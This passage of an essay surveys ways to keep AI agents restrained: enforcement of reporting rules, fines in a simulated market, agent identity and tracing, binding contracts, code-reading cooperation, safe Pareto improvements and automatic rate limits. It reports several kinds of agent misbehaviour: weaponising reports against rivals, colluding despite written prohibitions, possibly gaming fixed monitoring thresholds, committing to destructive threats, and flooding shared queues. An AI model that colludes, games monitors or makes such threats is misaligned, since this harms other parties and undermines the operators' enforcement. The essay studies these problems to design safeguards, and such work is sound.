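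Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism removed half as many compliant agents as the simplest rule did while catching the same share of violators. The table gives their overall scores for the specially trained agents. A score of 2 means roughly that violators were twice as likely as compliant agents to be removed, and a score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
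|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

In the fishery, where false accusations were rare, the milder RepVote did best. Backfire did worse than chance among the chatbots, but it scored highest in all three environments when the bad agents had explicit orders to abuse reports. An operator seldom knows which kind of agent it will face. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, and its lowest score was 1.77.

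The experiment is good evidence that agents can use a reporting system as a weapon, since the pattern also appeared in a second model family. It is weaker evidence that the repair would keep working, because Ye and Steinhardt divided agents into good and bad, and their calculations don't cover agents that coordinate their reports or adjust them to their current reliability. A clever opponent might also attack the small model that does the checking.

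### A prohibition alone, and a prohibition with fines

The claim that written prohibitions "do not bind under optimisation pressure" comes from *Institutional AI*, which tested it in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products and decided in every round how much of each to produce. Producing more of a product lowered its price. The firms couldn't talk, but they could see past output and profits, and they could collude by dividing the market, with each firm taking one product.

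The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had the aim of making a profit and no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion and market division. In the third, the enforced condition, a program monitored the firms' output and imposed penalties from a published list. These began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profits, and could end in suspension from the market. A firm that behaved well for two rounds earned a credit that reduced its penalty. Every round, both firms received a notice of their standing and how to recover it.

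The collusion score ran from 0 to 4. It measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with ordinary competition. The average was 3.10 without rules and 3.02 with the prohibition, a difference too small to mean much. With enforcement it was 1.82. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the prohibition and 6% with enforcement.

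Enforcement lowered average collusion for all three models tested and for every pairing of two different models. The written prohibition had mixed effects. Grok-4 Fast colluded less with it (2.40 instead of 3.20), while GPT-5 Mini colluded more (3.60 instead of 2.93). Each of these averages comes from only 15 runs, so some of the variation may be chance.

The threat of penalties alone didn't make the firms comply. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 enforced runs. The firms seem to have learned from paying fines, or from the notices they got every round about what the program monitored. The design can't separate these effects, because the firms under the prohibition got no such notices.

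A more serious weakness is that the program monitored specialisation and dominance, the same measures used to define collusion in the results. A firm could lower its score by producing just enough of its rival's product to avoid a fine, without competing much harder. The firms' total profit did fall, from about $79,800 a run to $66,800, but some of that drop came from the fines. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

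The result also provides little evidence about trained restraint, because the prohibition was text in the prompt and nobody had trained the models to follow it. The result does count against the common practice of adding a line to an agent's instructions and assuming the agent will obey it when obeying puts it at a disadvantage.

### Names, owners and copies

In both simulations, the enforcer always knew which agent had done what, and an offender couldn't return under a new identity. On an open network, an enforcer has to find out who is responsible, and that party has to stay identifiable until the penalty takes effect.

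*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes some mechanisms for this. Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its registered owner. Certification would let others verify claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval. An agent ID would be a unique identifier that carries such information. It would belong to a single instance, meaning one running agent with its own history, tools and user, because two instances of the same model can behave quite differently.

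Existing identifiers only partly help services track AI agents. A login token works on a single service, and an internet address can change or belong to several users at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) points out that blocking a malfunctioning agent on one service doesn't stop it from moving on to others. An agent can also divide a harmful task among sub-agents so that none appears to do much wrong. The paper suggests that an ID could link the sub-agents to the agent that created them.

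Penalties are weak when agents can easily get new names. If an agent can open a new account for 1, it can't lose more than 1 from a ban or a bad reputation, well short of the 8 needed to deter flooding when the operator catches one flood in four. The repaired reporting system would even encourage offenders to leave and rejoin under new names, because an agent with one false report has a reliability of 1/3, while a newcomer has 2/3. One person can also run many accounts at once (a Sybil attack) and have them all report the same rival.

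A platform could trust newcomers less, but that would also penalise honest ones. It could instead attach an agent's record to its owner, whose identity is harder to change than an account name. Every new copy of the agent would then inherit the offences of earlier ones.

Chan and colleagues warn that identity systems for agents collect personal information that can leak, and that losing anonymity can endanger people or discourage whistleblowers. An attacker can also steal an ID, or use it to find an agent worth hijacking. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only when needed, such as in a legal case. IDs also have little use until many other parties recognise them.

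*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without registering every agent in advance. An investigator places distinctive content where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent's model searches its records for that content to identify the customer. Distinctive wording worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. For owners who are trying to hide, the paper proposes a signal that survives paraphrasing because it is carried by the meaning of the text. Filtering out this signal makes the agent worse at its task. The method depends on the supplier's help, so it probably wouldn't work for a model that the owner runs on their own computers.

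The penalty must also take away something that matters to the agent or its principal. The firms in the market simulation had instructions to make a profit, so a fine counted against their goal. A ban is a weak deterrent if the agent is about to shut down anyway or its principal can start another copy.

A penalty that reaches the principal can work better, because the principal can change the agent's instructions or use a different agent. But a principal running dozens of agents may not notice that one has lost access to a service, and may treat small fines as a business expense. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, the penalty falls on a principal who did nothing wrong, so a fair system needs a way to appeal.

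### Who polices the enforcer

The certifiers that Chan and colleagues want could be incompetent or influenced by the companies they certify. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which sold privacy certificates to websites and often didn't check the privacy policies it claimed to verify. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A certificate that is easy to get appeals most to those who couldn't earn trust otherwise, so a lax registry of AI agents could attract the least trustworthy agents.

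Chan and colleagues suggest supervising certifiers and making them disclose how they work. The enforcement program in *Institutional AI* is a more detailed attempt at openness. It publishes its rules and penalties before the market opens, can take only the actions listed there, and records each one in a log that nobody can alter. Outsiders can use the log to check whether the program followed its rules, but not whether the rules were good. The log helps only if someone with the power to act reads it.

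The communities Ostrom studied chose monitors who were users themselves or answered to the users, and the users also had a say in the rules. For AI agents, the principals would presumably have that say, since agents that wrote their own rules might write them to suit a cartel. A platform owned by one of the competing companies would be a poor enforcer because it might also serve its own interests.

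Adding supervisors can't solve the problem completely, because each new supervisor needs supervision too. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes the economist Robert Sugden's view that law enforcement "just is a social convention". On this view, officials enforce the rules because they expect other officials to do the same, and most people comply because they expect others to comply. The operator of a single platform depends less on these expectations, since it can close an account whatever the agents expect. But when agents from rival companies meet outside any platform, there may be nobody with that power, and a published list of penalties is then just another written prohibition.

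## The view that agents can bind themselves by agreement

People can rely on a stranger's promise when a court will make the stranger pay for breaking it. Two AI agents that meet outside any platform may have no such court, or none that acts fast enough, but some game theorists think software could make their agreements binding without one. A program can hold deposits from both agents and pay one of them as soon as the other breaks their agreement. Unlike a person, an agent can also show a rival its code, so that the rival can check how it will decide.

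If agents can bind themselves in these ways, restraint requires much less than it does under the other views. The agents can be selfish, they can be strangers who will never meet again, and nobody has to be in charge of both.

### A contract for the server queue

Suppose the two agents that share a server sign a contract before they start. If one floods the queue while the other keeps a steady pace, the flooder pays the other 3. The payoffs, with A's first, become:

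| | B keeps a steady pace | B floods the queue |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a steady pace** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A floods the queue** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps a steady pace, A gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by flooding. If B floods, A gets 3 by keeping a steady pace and 1 by flooding. A steady pace is therefore best for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both have a reason to sign the contract, because without it they would flood and get 1 each.

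Any payment above 2 would work. Unlike an operator's fine, it goes to the victim, so an agent that keeps a steady pace loses nothing when its rival floods. But it depends as much on detection. If the program holding the deposits detects only one flood in four, the payment has to be above 8, as the fine did.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, applied such contracts to multi-agent reinforcement learning. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the contract transfers reward between the agents whenever its conditions hold, but they can still take any action.

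Looser arrangements achieve less. If agents can give each other reward but can't commit to doing so, the equilibria of the game stay the same. If they can promise actions but not reward, no selfish agent will promise to do a job that benefits only the others.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if every agent can observe the whole game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, the agents get the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium without empty threats, which are threats an agent would not carry out if the moment came. The agent that proposes the contract has to leave the others as well off as they would be without it, but keeps the rest of the reward, so it gains by making the total as large as possible.

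This can be very unfair. In the server queue, B gets 1 from mutual flooding if there is no contract, so A could add a signing fee of 2 for B to pay. Both agents would then keep a steady pace, but A would end up with 5 and B still with 1. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve the problem, because an agent may use its own proposal to strengthen its position before the next proposal, and the total payoff can fall short of the maximum. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, which may also lower the total.

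They tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate in groups of every size, and in groups of eight each agent received 8 instead of 1. In the river-cleaning game that Hughes and colleagues had used, the contract made the other agents pay an agent for each piece of waste it removed. In a traffic game, an ambulance lost 100 for every moment of delay while the cars ahead of it lost 1, and the ambulance could pay cars to let it through. Without payments, no deal in that game could have helped everyone, because a car that waits only loses.

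With four or eight agents at the river, ordinary training was inadequate because the agents had to learn which contracts to propose before they knew how they would behave under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had the agents first play under randomly drawn contracts, then learn which ones to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, agents trained this way earned at least as much in total as a single controller trained to run all of them, except when two agents gathered apples on a large grid. There, the agents could avoid each other, and those trained without contracts did best.

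These experiments show that selfish learners can find and use a good contract when someone has written most of it for them. The researchers designed the conditions by hand for each game and left the agents only one number to choose, such as the price of a cleaned square. The agents also could not break a contract, because it changed the reward they were trained to maximise. An agent outside a simulation could refuse to pay, unless someone else already held its money.

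### Promises written in code

A contract of this kind needs a means of payment and a record of what each agent did, but agents that can read each other's code may need neither. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program reads the other's code and then cooperates or defects. If neither player can gain by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium.

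The simplest cooperative program of this kind cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players in the server queue submit it, both get 3. If only one of them submits it, the other player gets at most 1, because the program defects. So neither player gains by switching to a different program, even though they play only once.

This rule is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program would defect against a copy of itself if a programmer had added a comment to the copy, which is a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. Agents written separately by two companies would never cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible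 cliques. A list of approved programs would help a little, but someone would have to judge every program in advance.

An agent could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish.

Barasz and colleagues instead describe a program, FairBot, that examines its opponent's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its system of logic proves only true statements, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

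It is harder to see what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems they might both wait and then both defect. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Suppose a system of logic can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

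1. The statement is "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement had a proof, each FairBot would find it, learn that the other cooperates, and cooperate too. The statement would then be true. This follows from the two programs' code, so the system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement itself. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

A parallel argument for mutual defection fails, because a FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation. A player who replaced its FairBot with a defector would lower its payoff from 3 to 1, so two FairBots are in equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also shows. FairBots still cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, and some do even when they use different systems of logic.

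FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so scores 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Their PrudentBot requires a second proof, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits unconditional cooperators. This is hardly an improvement in restraint, because PrudentBot would exploit an agent trained to be kind to everyone.

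Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but they can still cooperate if they search only up to a fixed proof length, provided the limit is high enough. Barasz and colleagues admit that their programs are often far from efficient. Language models pose a bigger problem, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and nobody knows how to prove what one will do in a negotiation. The method seems better suited to a short program that controls what an agent can sign or spend.

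### A less harmful substitute for a fight

When agents can read each other's code, many agreements become stable, but the agents still have to choose one. In the game of chicken, two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve will refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) note in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if both drivers expect to win, no agreement will seem worthwhile to both. Each driver also has a reason to pretend to expect a win.

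*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a kind of agreement that doesn't require the parties to settle who would have won. The parties let their delegates bargain as hard as they would have anyway, and agree only that if the bargaining ends in a fight, a less harmful outcome will replace the fight. Such an agreement is called a safe Pareto improvement because it can make the parties better off and leaves none of them worse off, however the delegates bargain.

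In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a delegate. A delegate can send the army to demand the desert, or keep it at home and yield. If both demand the desert, they fight a war. The countries could instead keep no armies and send only their leaders to make demands, so that a clash would do no damage. They therefore tell their delegates to use only leaders, but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war.

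| | Value to the countries with armies | Value in the delegates' instructions | Value to the countries with leaders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **First demands, second yields** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **First yields, second demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both yield** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, each gets what it would have got without the agreement. Neither country has to know how likely war was. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in sixteen, and the agreement raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1.

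The false value in the instructions is essential. If the delegates valued a clash between leaders at its true worth of 1, demanding would always be better than yielding, so both would always demand and each country would get 1. A country whose rival would have yielded to its army would then get 1 instead of 2.

Nobody loses by such an agreement if four conditions hold:

- Every outcome is at least as good for each party as the outcome it replaces.
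- The delegates never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way.
- Each party's instructions are visible and binding, and apply only if the other party gives matching ones. Otherwise, a country could send its army against a rival that had none.
- The agreement doesn't lead anyone to demand more than before.

The last condition comes from the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. A country might appoint a more aggressive delegate once a clash no longer means war, much as insured people may take more risks. The Center's main proposal is that each party make the same demands whether or not the other joins the agreement.

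A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose an agent guards a company's customer database, and its designer makes it care slightly more about a worthless decoy file than about the database. An extortioner then does better by threatening the decoy. The agent gives in as often as it would have if the database were threatened, so the extortioner has no reason to object. But if the agent refuses and the extortioner carries out the threat, the company loses only the decoy.

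Two agents could also agree to accept the result of a simulated war if their talks fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a historical precedent, single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

It may be hard to give an agent a false goal, and harder to convince a rival that the agent has it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a version in which the players keep their real goals. Each driver in a game of chicken writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and the drivers have agreed in advance what they will do and pay each other for each combination. In one example, a crash is worth −9 to each driver, a win 5, backing down 1 and a tie 3. The second driver also has an option that it would never choose without being paid, which gives the first driver 8 and itself nothing. Because 8 is more than the drivers' combined payoff from any other outcome, they can share the surplus.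 Under the agreement, a crash on paper is worth −2 to each driver, a win 5, backing down 3 and a tie 4.

Each payoff has moved halfway towards 5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and no outcome is worse for either. But the clash has to stay unpleasant, so the drivers make it worth −2 by agreeing to a lottery that still ends in a real crash five times in twelve.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Payments made safe improvements available much more often and made them larger. Payments also tended to make it harder for the parties to agree on which improvement to use, since a payment can favour either side, and this disagreement could itself lead to conflict.

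*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a partial solution, in which programs that fail to agree can renegotiate. Each program proposes outcomes that are better for both, and they adopt one that both have proposed. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, each agent then has a reason to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. This depends on assumptions about what the agents believe, such as that no agent expects those who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who do.

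### Bargaining, mediation and a fixed formula

An agreement still needs terms, which language-model agents can work out in conversation, either directly or through a mediator. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on a simulated power grid.

Two agents, both running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, shared control of diesel generators and batteries. One agent's goal was to keep costs down, which at the hour tested meant running the generators and drawing on the batteries. The other's goal was to keep reserves for an emergency, which meant saving fuel and charging the batteries. In direct bargaining, the agents exchanged offers. In mediation, a third agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. Under the fixed procedure, a program calculated a weighted average of the proposals and sent it back for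 another round.

The program gave more weight to the agent that had moved further. An agent's weight was the distance between its opening proposal and the latest average, divided by the distance between its current proposal and that average. For example, an agent that started 10 units away and was now 5 away had a weight of 2. The formula rewards compromise, but an agent might exploit it by opening with an exaggerated demand and then dropping it.

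Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials. The table shows each agent's average success, where 1 is its best possible result and 0 is its worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Splitting the difference at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat splitting the difference, because the agents had different priorities. The cost agent gave up diesel, which mattered less to it, in return for some use of the batteries. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made the outcomes fairer and more consistent but less efficient. Direct bargaining came closest to deals in which neither agent could do better without the other doing worse, but its results varied widely.

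The averages don't clearly support the conclusion about fairness. The gap between the two agents was 0.07 under both direct bargaining and the formula, and 0.12 with the mediator. The finding may still be right, because lopsided deals that favour different agents in different trials can cancel out in an average. But an operator choosing on these averages alone would pick direct bargaining over the formula, since both agents did better under direct bargaining.

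In one trial, the agents agreed after 5 rounds of direct bargaining and after 9 rounds with the mediator. Under the formula, they still disagreed after 10 rounds because the reserve agent refused to let the batteries discharge. The program then imposed its last average. Direct bargaining and mediation have no such fallback unless someone adds one.

The experiment's conditions favoured negotiation. It covered a single hour, both agents had a tool that calculated compromises and instructions to seek agreement, and neither could sabotage the other. It also compared ways of finding a deal but not ways of making agents keep one.

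### Threats and races to commit

Any mechanism that makes promises binding can also make threats binding. An agent that can commit itself to cooperating may also be able to commit itself to wrecking a shared codebase unless its rival leaves. In the game of chicken, having code that its opponent can read would let an agent prove that it will never swerve.

Designers could respond by building only devices that require consent, since a contract that any agent can veto is useless for making threats. But the terms of a contract depend on what each side would get without one. In the server queue, if A can first lower B's no-contract payoff from 1 to −1, A can raise the signing fee from 2 to 4. Consent therefore offers little protection to an agent whose rival can hurt it before negotiations begin.

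Binding demands also give an advantage to whoever goes first. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Whichever does so first leaves the other to choose between 40% and a fight. But if it takes time to verify the other's demand, both may commit before either finds out, and their demands then add up to 120%. An AI could promise to back down if the other had already made an incompatible demand, but that would give its rival a reason to make one.

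A neutral server that received both commitments at once would remove the advantage of committing first. The demands could still clash, in which case a safe Pareto improvement might help. In another of the Center's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor they will build together. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both agents' programs include a clause that replaces the device with an ordinary struggle for control, the agents still fight, but without using the device.

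This works only if the agents allow for the clause when they make their commitments. The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use such agreements without outside help, but it worries that early AIs or their developers could rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval, but this would also prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when no human was available to approve it. The Center has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these agreements, though it calls this evidence anecdotal.

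### Whether the displayed code is the code that runs

An agent could show its rival a copy of FairBot and then run a program that always defects. Program equilibrium assumes this can't happen. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest using smart contracts, which anyone can verify because they are programs that run on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. This works well for payments between accounts on the ledger but less well for the server queue, because the ledger holds no information about who flooded the server unless someone enters it, and whoever does so could be wrong or dishonest.

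Agents don't always have to verify commitments in advance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that the parties can check afterwards. Checking afterwards may be enough if a cheater would lose a large deposit when caught.

Some agreements require more than knowing which program ran. To be sure a rival isn't demanding more because of a safe Pareto improvement, an agent has to know what the rival would have demanded without it. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes surrogate goals could avoid this problem, since a rival might only have to verify that the agent's goal had changed, but it treats the question as open. Verifying a language model's actual goals would also be difficult.

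Governments have a similar problem when they try to reassure each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It says rivals might not believe the promise because a country that becomes much more powerful may no longer care about penalties that once seemed large, and because its leaders or their aims may change.

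Software can do better on the second problem, because an agent's code can stay the same for as long as a contract lasts. But a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so a contract would have to forbid replacement or end when it happened. The first problem remains. In the server queue, a payment of 3 is enough when a lone flooder gets 5. If one urgent job raises the flooder's payoff to 20, the payment has to be above 17, and the agents would have had to deposit that much in advance.

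## The view that limits should not depend on the agents

Some engineers and regulators would rather build limits into the systems where agents interact than rely on the agents' incentives, character or promises. For example, a server can accept at most ten requests a minute from each account, without requiring deposits. An urgent job may give an agent a stronger reason to flood the server, but its eleventh request in a minute will still fail. The limit also works on an agent that has misunderstood its instructions or been taken over by an attacker, because nobody has to find out why it is misbehaving.

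The main argument for this view is that agents can act too fast for people to intervene. Anthropic points out that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Agents, however, can interact many times a second. Hammond and colleagues list destabilising dynamics, in which agents' reactions to one another reinforce themselves, among the main risk factors in groups of agents. Such a spiral may be over before a person has read the first alert. An automatic limit can act as fast as the agents do, and computer networks and stock exchanges have used such limits for decades.

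### Backing off on a crowded network

In October 1986, the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Jacobson found in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) that the software sending the data was part of the cause.

Computers send data over the internet in small packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. If an acknowledgement takes too long, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. But on a crowded network, many packets are just late. The extra copies add to the crowding, which delays more packets and leads to more copies. Jacobson calls this "the network equivalent of pouring gasoline on a fire", and the resulting breakdown is known as congestion collapse.

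The remedy, which he credits to another researcher, Jain, is for each sender to raise its rate slowly and cut it sharply when the network is congested. A lost packet is the sign of congestion. On most networks, damage in transit rarely destroys packets, so a loss probably means that the network had no room. The sender can therefore detect congestion without any message from its rivals.

Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 10 and start at rates of 2 and 6. Each raises its rate by 1 per step, and both halve their rates when the total exceeds 10.

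| | Sender A | Sender B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| **Step 1** | 3 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| **Step 2** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| **Both halve** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **Step 3** | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| **Step 4** | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| **Step 5** | 5 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| **Both halve** | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 1 |

Adding 1 to both rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, while halving both rates halves the gap. The senders therefore approach equal shares without bargaining or knowing each other's rates. If they raised their rates by a percentage instead, B would always send three times as much as A. Jacobson rejected percentage increases for a different reason. A network is easy to overload and slow to recover, and fast increases make it swing wildly between overload and recovery.

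He tested the rule, along with other changes to the software, by running four file transfers over one link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the transfers used the whole link.

The shares were still unequal, with two transfers getting 8 kilobytes a second and two getting 4.5. The slower pair got less because they were sending to computers with older software, which acknowledged packets in larger batches and so caused more losses. Senders converge on equal shares only if congestion affects them equally.

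### When one sender never backs off

Now suppose that B stays at 8 whatever happens. When A reaches 3, the total is 11 and A halves its rate to 1.5. A keeps raising its rate and having to cut it again, so it ends up moving between about 1 and 2 while B keeps its 8. A's restraint protects B from the congestion that B causes. If B also kept raising its rate, it would eventually fill the link by itself, and if A then ignored the rule too, the network could collapse again.

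Some senders therefore have little reason to adopt the rule. In Jacobson's test, the fastest transfer under the old software got 8 kilobytes a second, as much as any transfer got under the new software.

Yet the norm has largely held. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* suggests that it spread because engineers had only a few operating systems to change, the people who could change them formed a small community, and nothing inside the network had to be altered. Building the rule into the operating system probably helped to preserve it. Most programs use the system's standard way of sending data, so they back off even though their programmers never thought about it. Cheating takes deliberate effort, and most users would notice little benefit.

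This restraint is built into the senders, so it doesn't fully meet the aim of a limit that works whatever the agents want. Jacobson recognised this weakness. He wrote that senders can keep total traffic within capacity, but only the gateways, the machines where traffic flows meet, have enough information to ensure fair shares. He proposed that gateways signal congestion by dropping packets. A sender that took more than its fair share would then lose most of its packets, while well-behaved senders would lose few.

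### A queue with no back-off rule

Anthropic's job-queue experiment, in which agents' programs asked for a slot 30 times a second, shows what can happen when a shared resource has neither safeguard. In one run, the queue accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled without the flood of requests, so it is unclear how much work the agents lost.

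Back-off in the operating system wouldn't have prevented this, because it governs how fast a computer sends packets, not how often a program makes requests. A similar rule could govern requests. If each program waited one second after its first refusal and doubled the wait after each later one, it would make 12 requests in the first hour instead of 108,000. Jacobson thought doubling the wait was the only workable way to space repeated attempts to send a packet.

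An agent that ignored the doubling rule would get more than its share of slots, so the queue would have to enforce the wait by discarding early requests. A better design could keep each request until a slot came free, which would make repeat requests pointless. Both designs treat selfish and considerate agents alike, provided that no agent can open extra accounts.

Anthropic suggests a different remedy, a central forum where agents agree on good practice. It says this would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate. An enforced wait depends on none of these, but agents could use a forum to settle questions that a waiting rule can't, such as whose job is most urgent.

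### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, describes similar swings in many of the nearly 8,000 shares and funds that traded that day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, wrote it with the futures regulator, the CFTC.

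Much of the investigation concerned the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. In the worst half-hour, trading in it was ten times the average, according to CFTC staff quoted in FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting*, and offers to buy became scarce. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that buyers were offering 1056.50 when trading resumed, and that the price rose more than 40 points, to 1097, in the next three minutes. CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal.

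Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, but it is long enough for automated traders to place new orders. The pause seems to have worked because buyers were available and needed only a moment to return. One event can't prove this, since prices might have turned anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. If a company really has lost half its value, no pause will bring buyers back at the old price.

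### Do halts calm markets or hurry the sellers?

After the crash, US exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for any single share whose price moved too fast, and later added price bands. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), the bands are set around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and their width depends on the kind of security, its last closing price and the time of day.

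A price limit prevents trades beyond a certain price but lets others continue, while a circuit breaker stops all trading for a time. In the simulated market of *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), the two prevented price falls about equally well when they had the same settings. The price limit did worse when its look-back period was shorter than the time traders left their orders open, and many sell orders piled up around the limit.

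Real traders may also anticipate the limit. If they fear being unable to sell once trading stops, they sell sooner, which pushes the price toward the limit. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* cites earlier work in which a circuit breaker sometimes caused a sharp fall in this way. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) calls the earlier evidence controversial. Some studies found that price limits worked well when prices fell, while others found that they merely delayed the volatility and interfered with trading. The paper itself reports a calming effect.

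The same incentive could arise among AI agents. If a shared server shuts down for ten minutes whenever it receives 10,000 requests in an hour, an agent that sees the count reach 9,000 has a reason to send all its remaining requests immediately. Copies of one model are likely to notice this at the same time. A separate limit for each agent removes this incentive, because one agent's requests don't use up another's allowance.

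An automatic limit also has to measure the right thing. On 9 March 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stopped US share trading for 15 minutes (Ponczek and Hajric, 2020, *Market-wide stock trading halts 15 minutes after S&P 500 falls 7%*). Overnight limits on futures had already made it harder to tell what shares were worth. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers, Part 1* calculates that up-to-date prices would have triggered the halt one second after the market opened. The halt came after 4 minutes and 13 seconds because the official index used the previous day's price for each share that had not yet had a qualifying trade.

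An industry group, the MWCB Working Group, nevertheless recommended making the market-wide rules permanent without changes. It also recommended a second, independent calculation of the index. After a market fall in 1997, SEC staff had concluded that regulators and exchanges must keep monitoring and revising such safeguards as markets change. Agents may change faster than markets do, so thresholds that suit one generation of models could be useless for the next.

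### When to stop and ask

A pause gives agents time but no new information about what their principals want. If two agents have incompatible instructions, a person may have to choose between the instructions. Some agents in Anthropic's code-migration test asked for a person without being prompted to.

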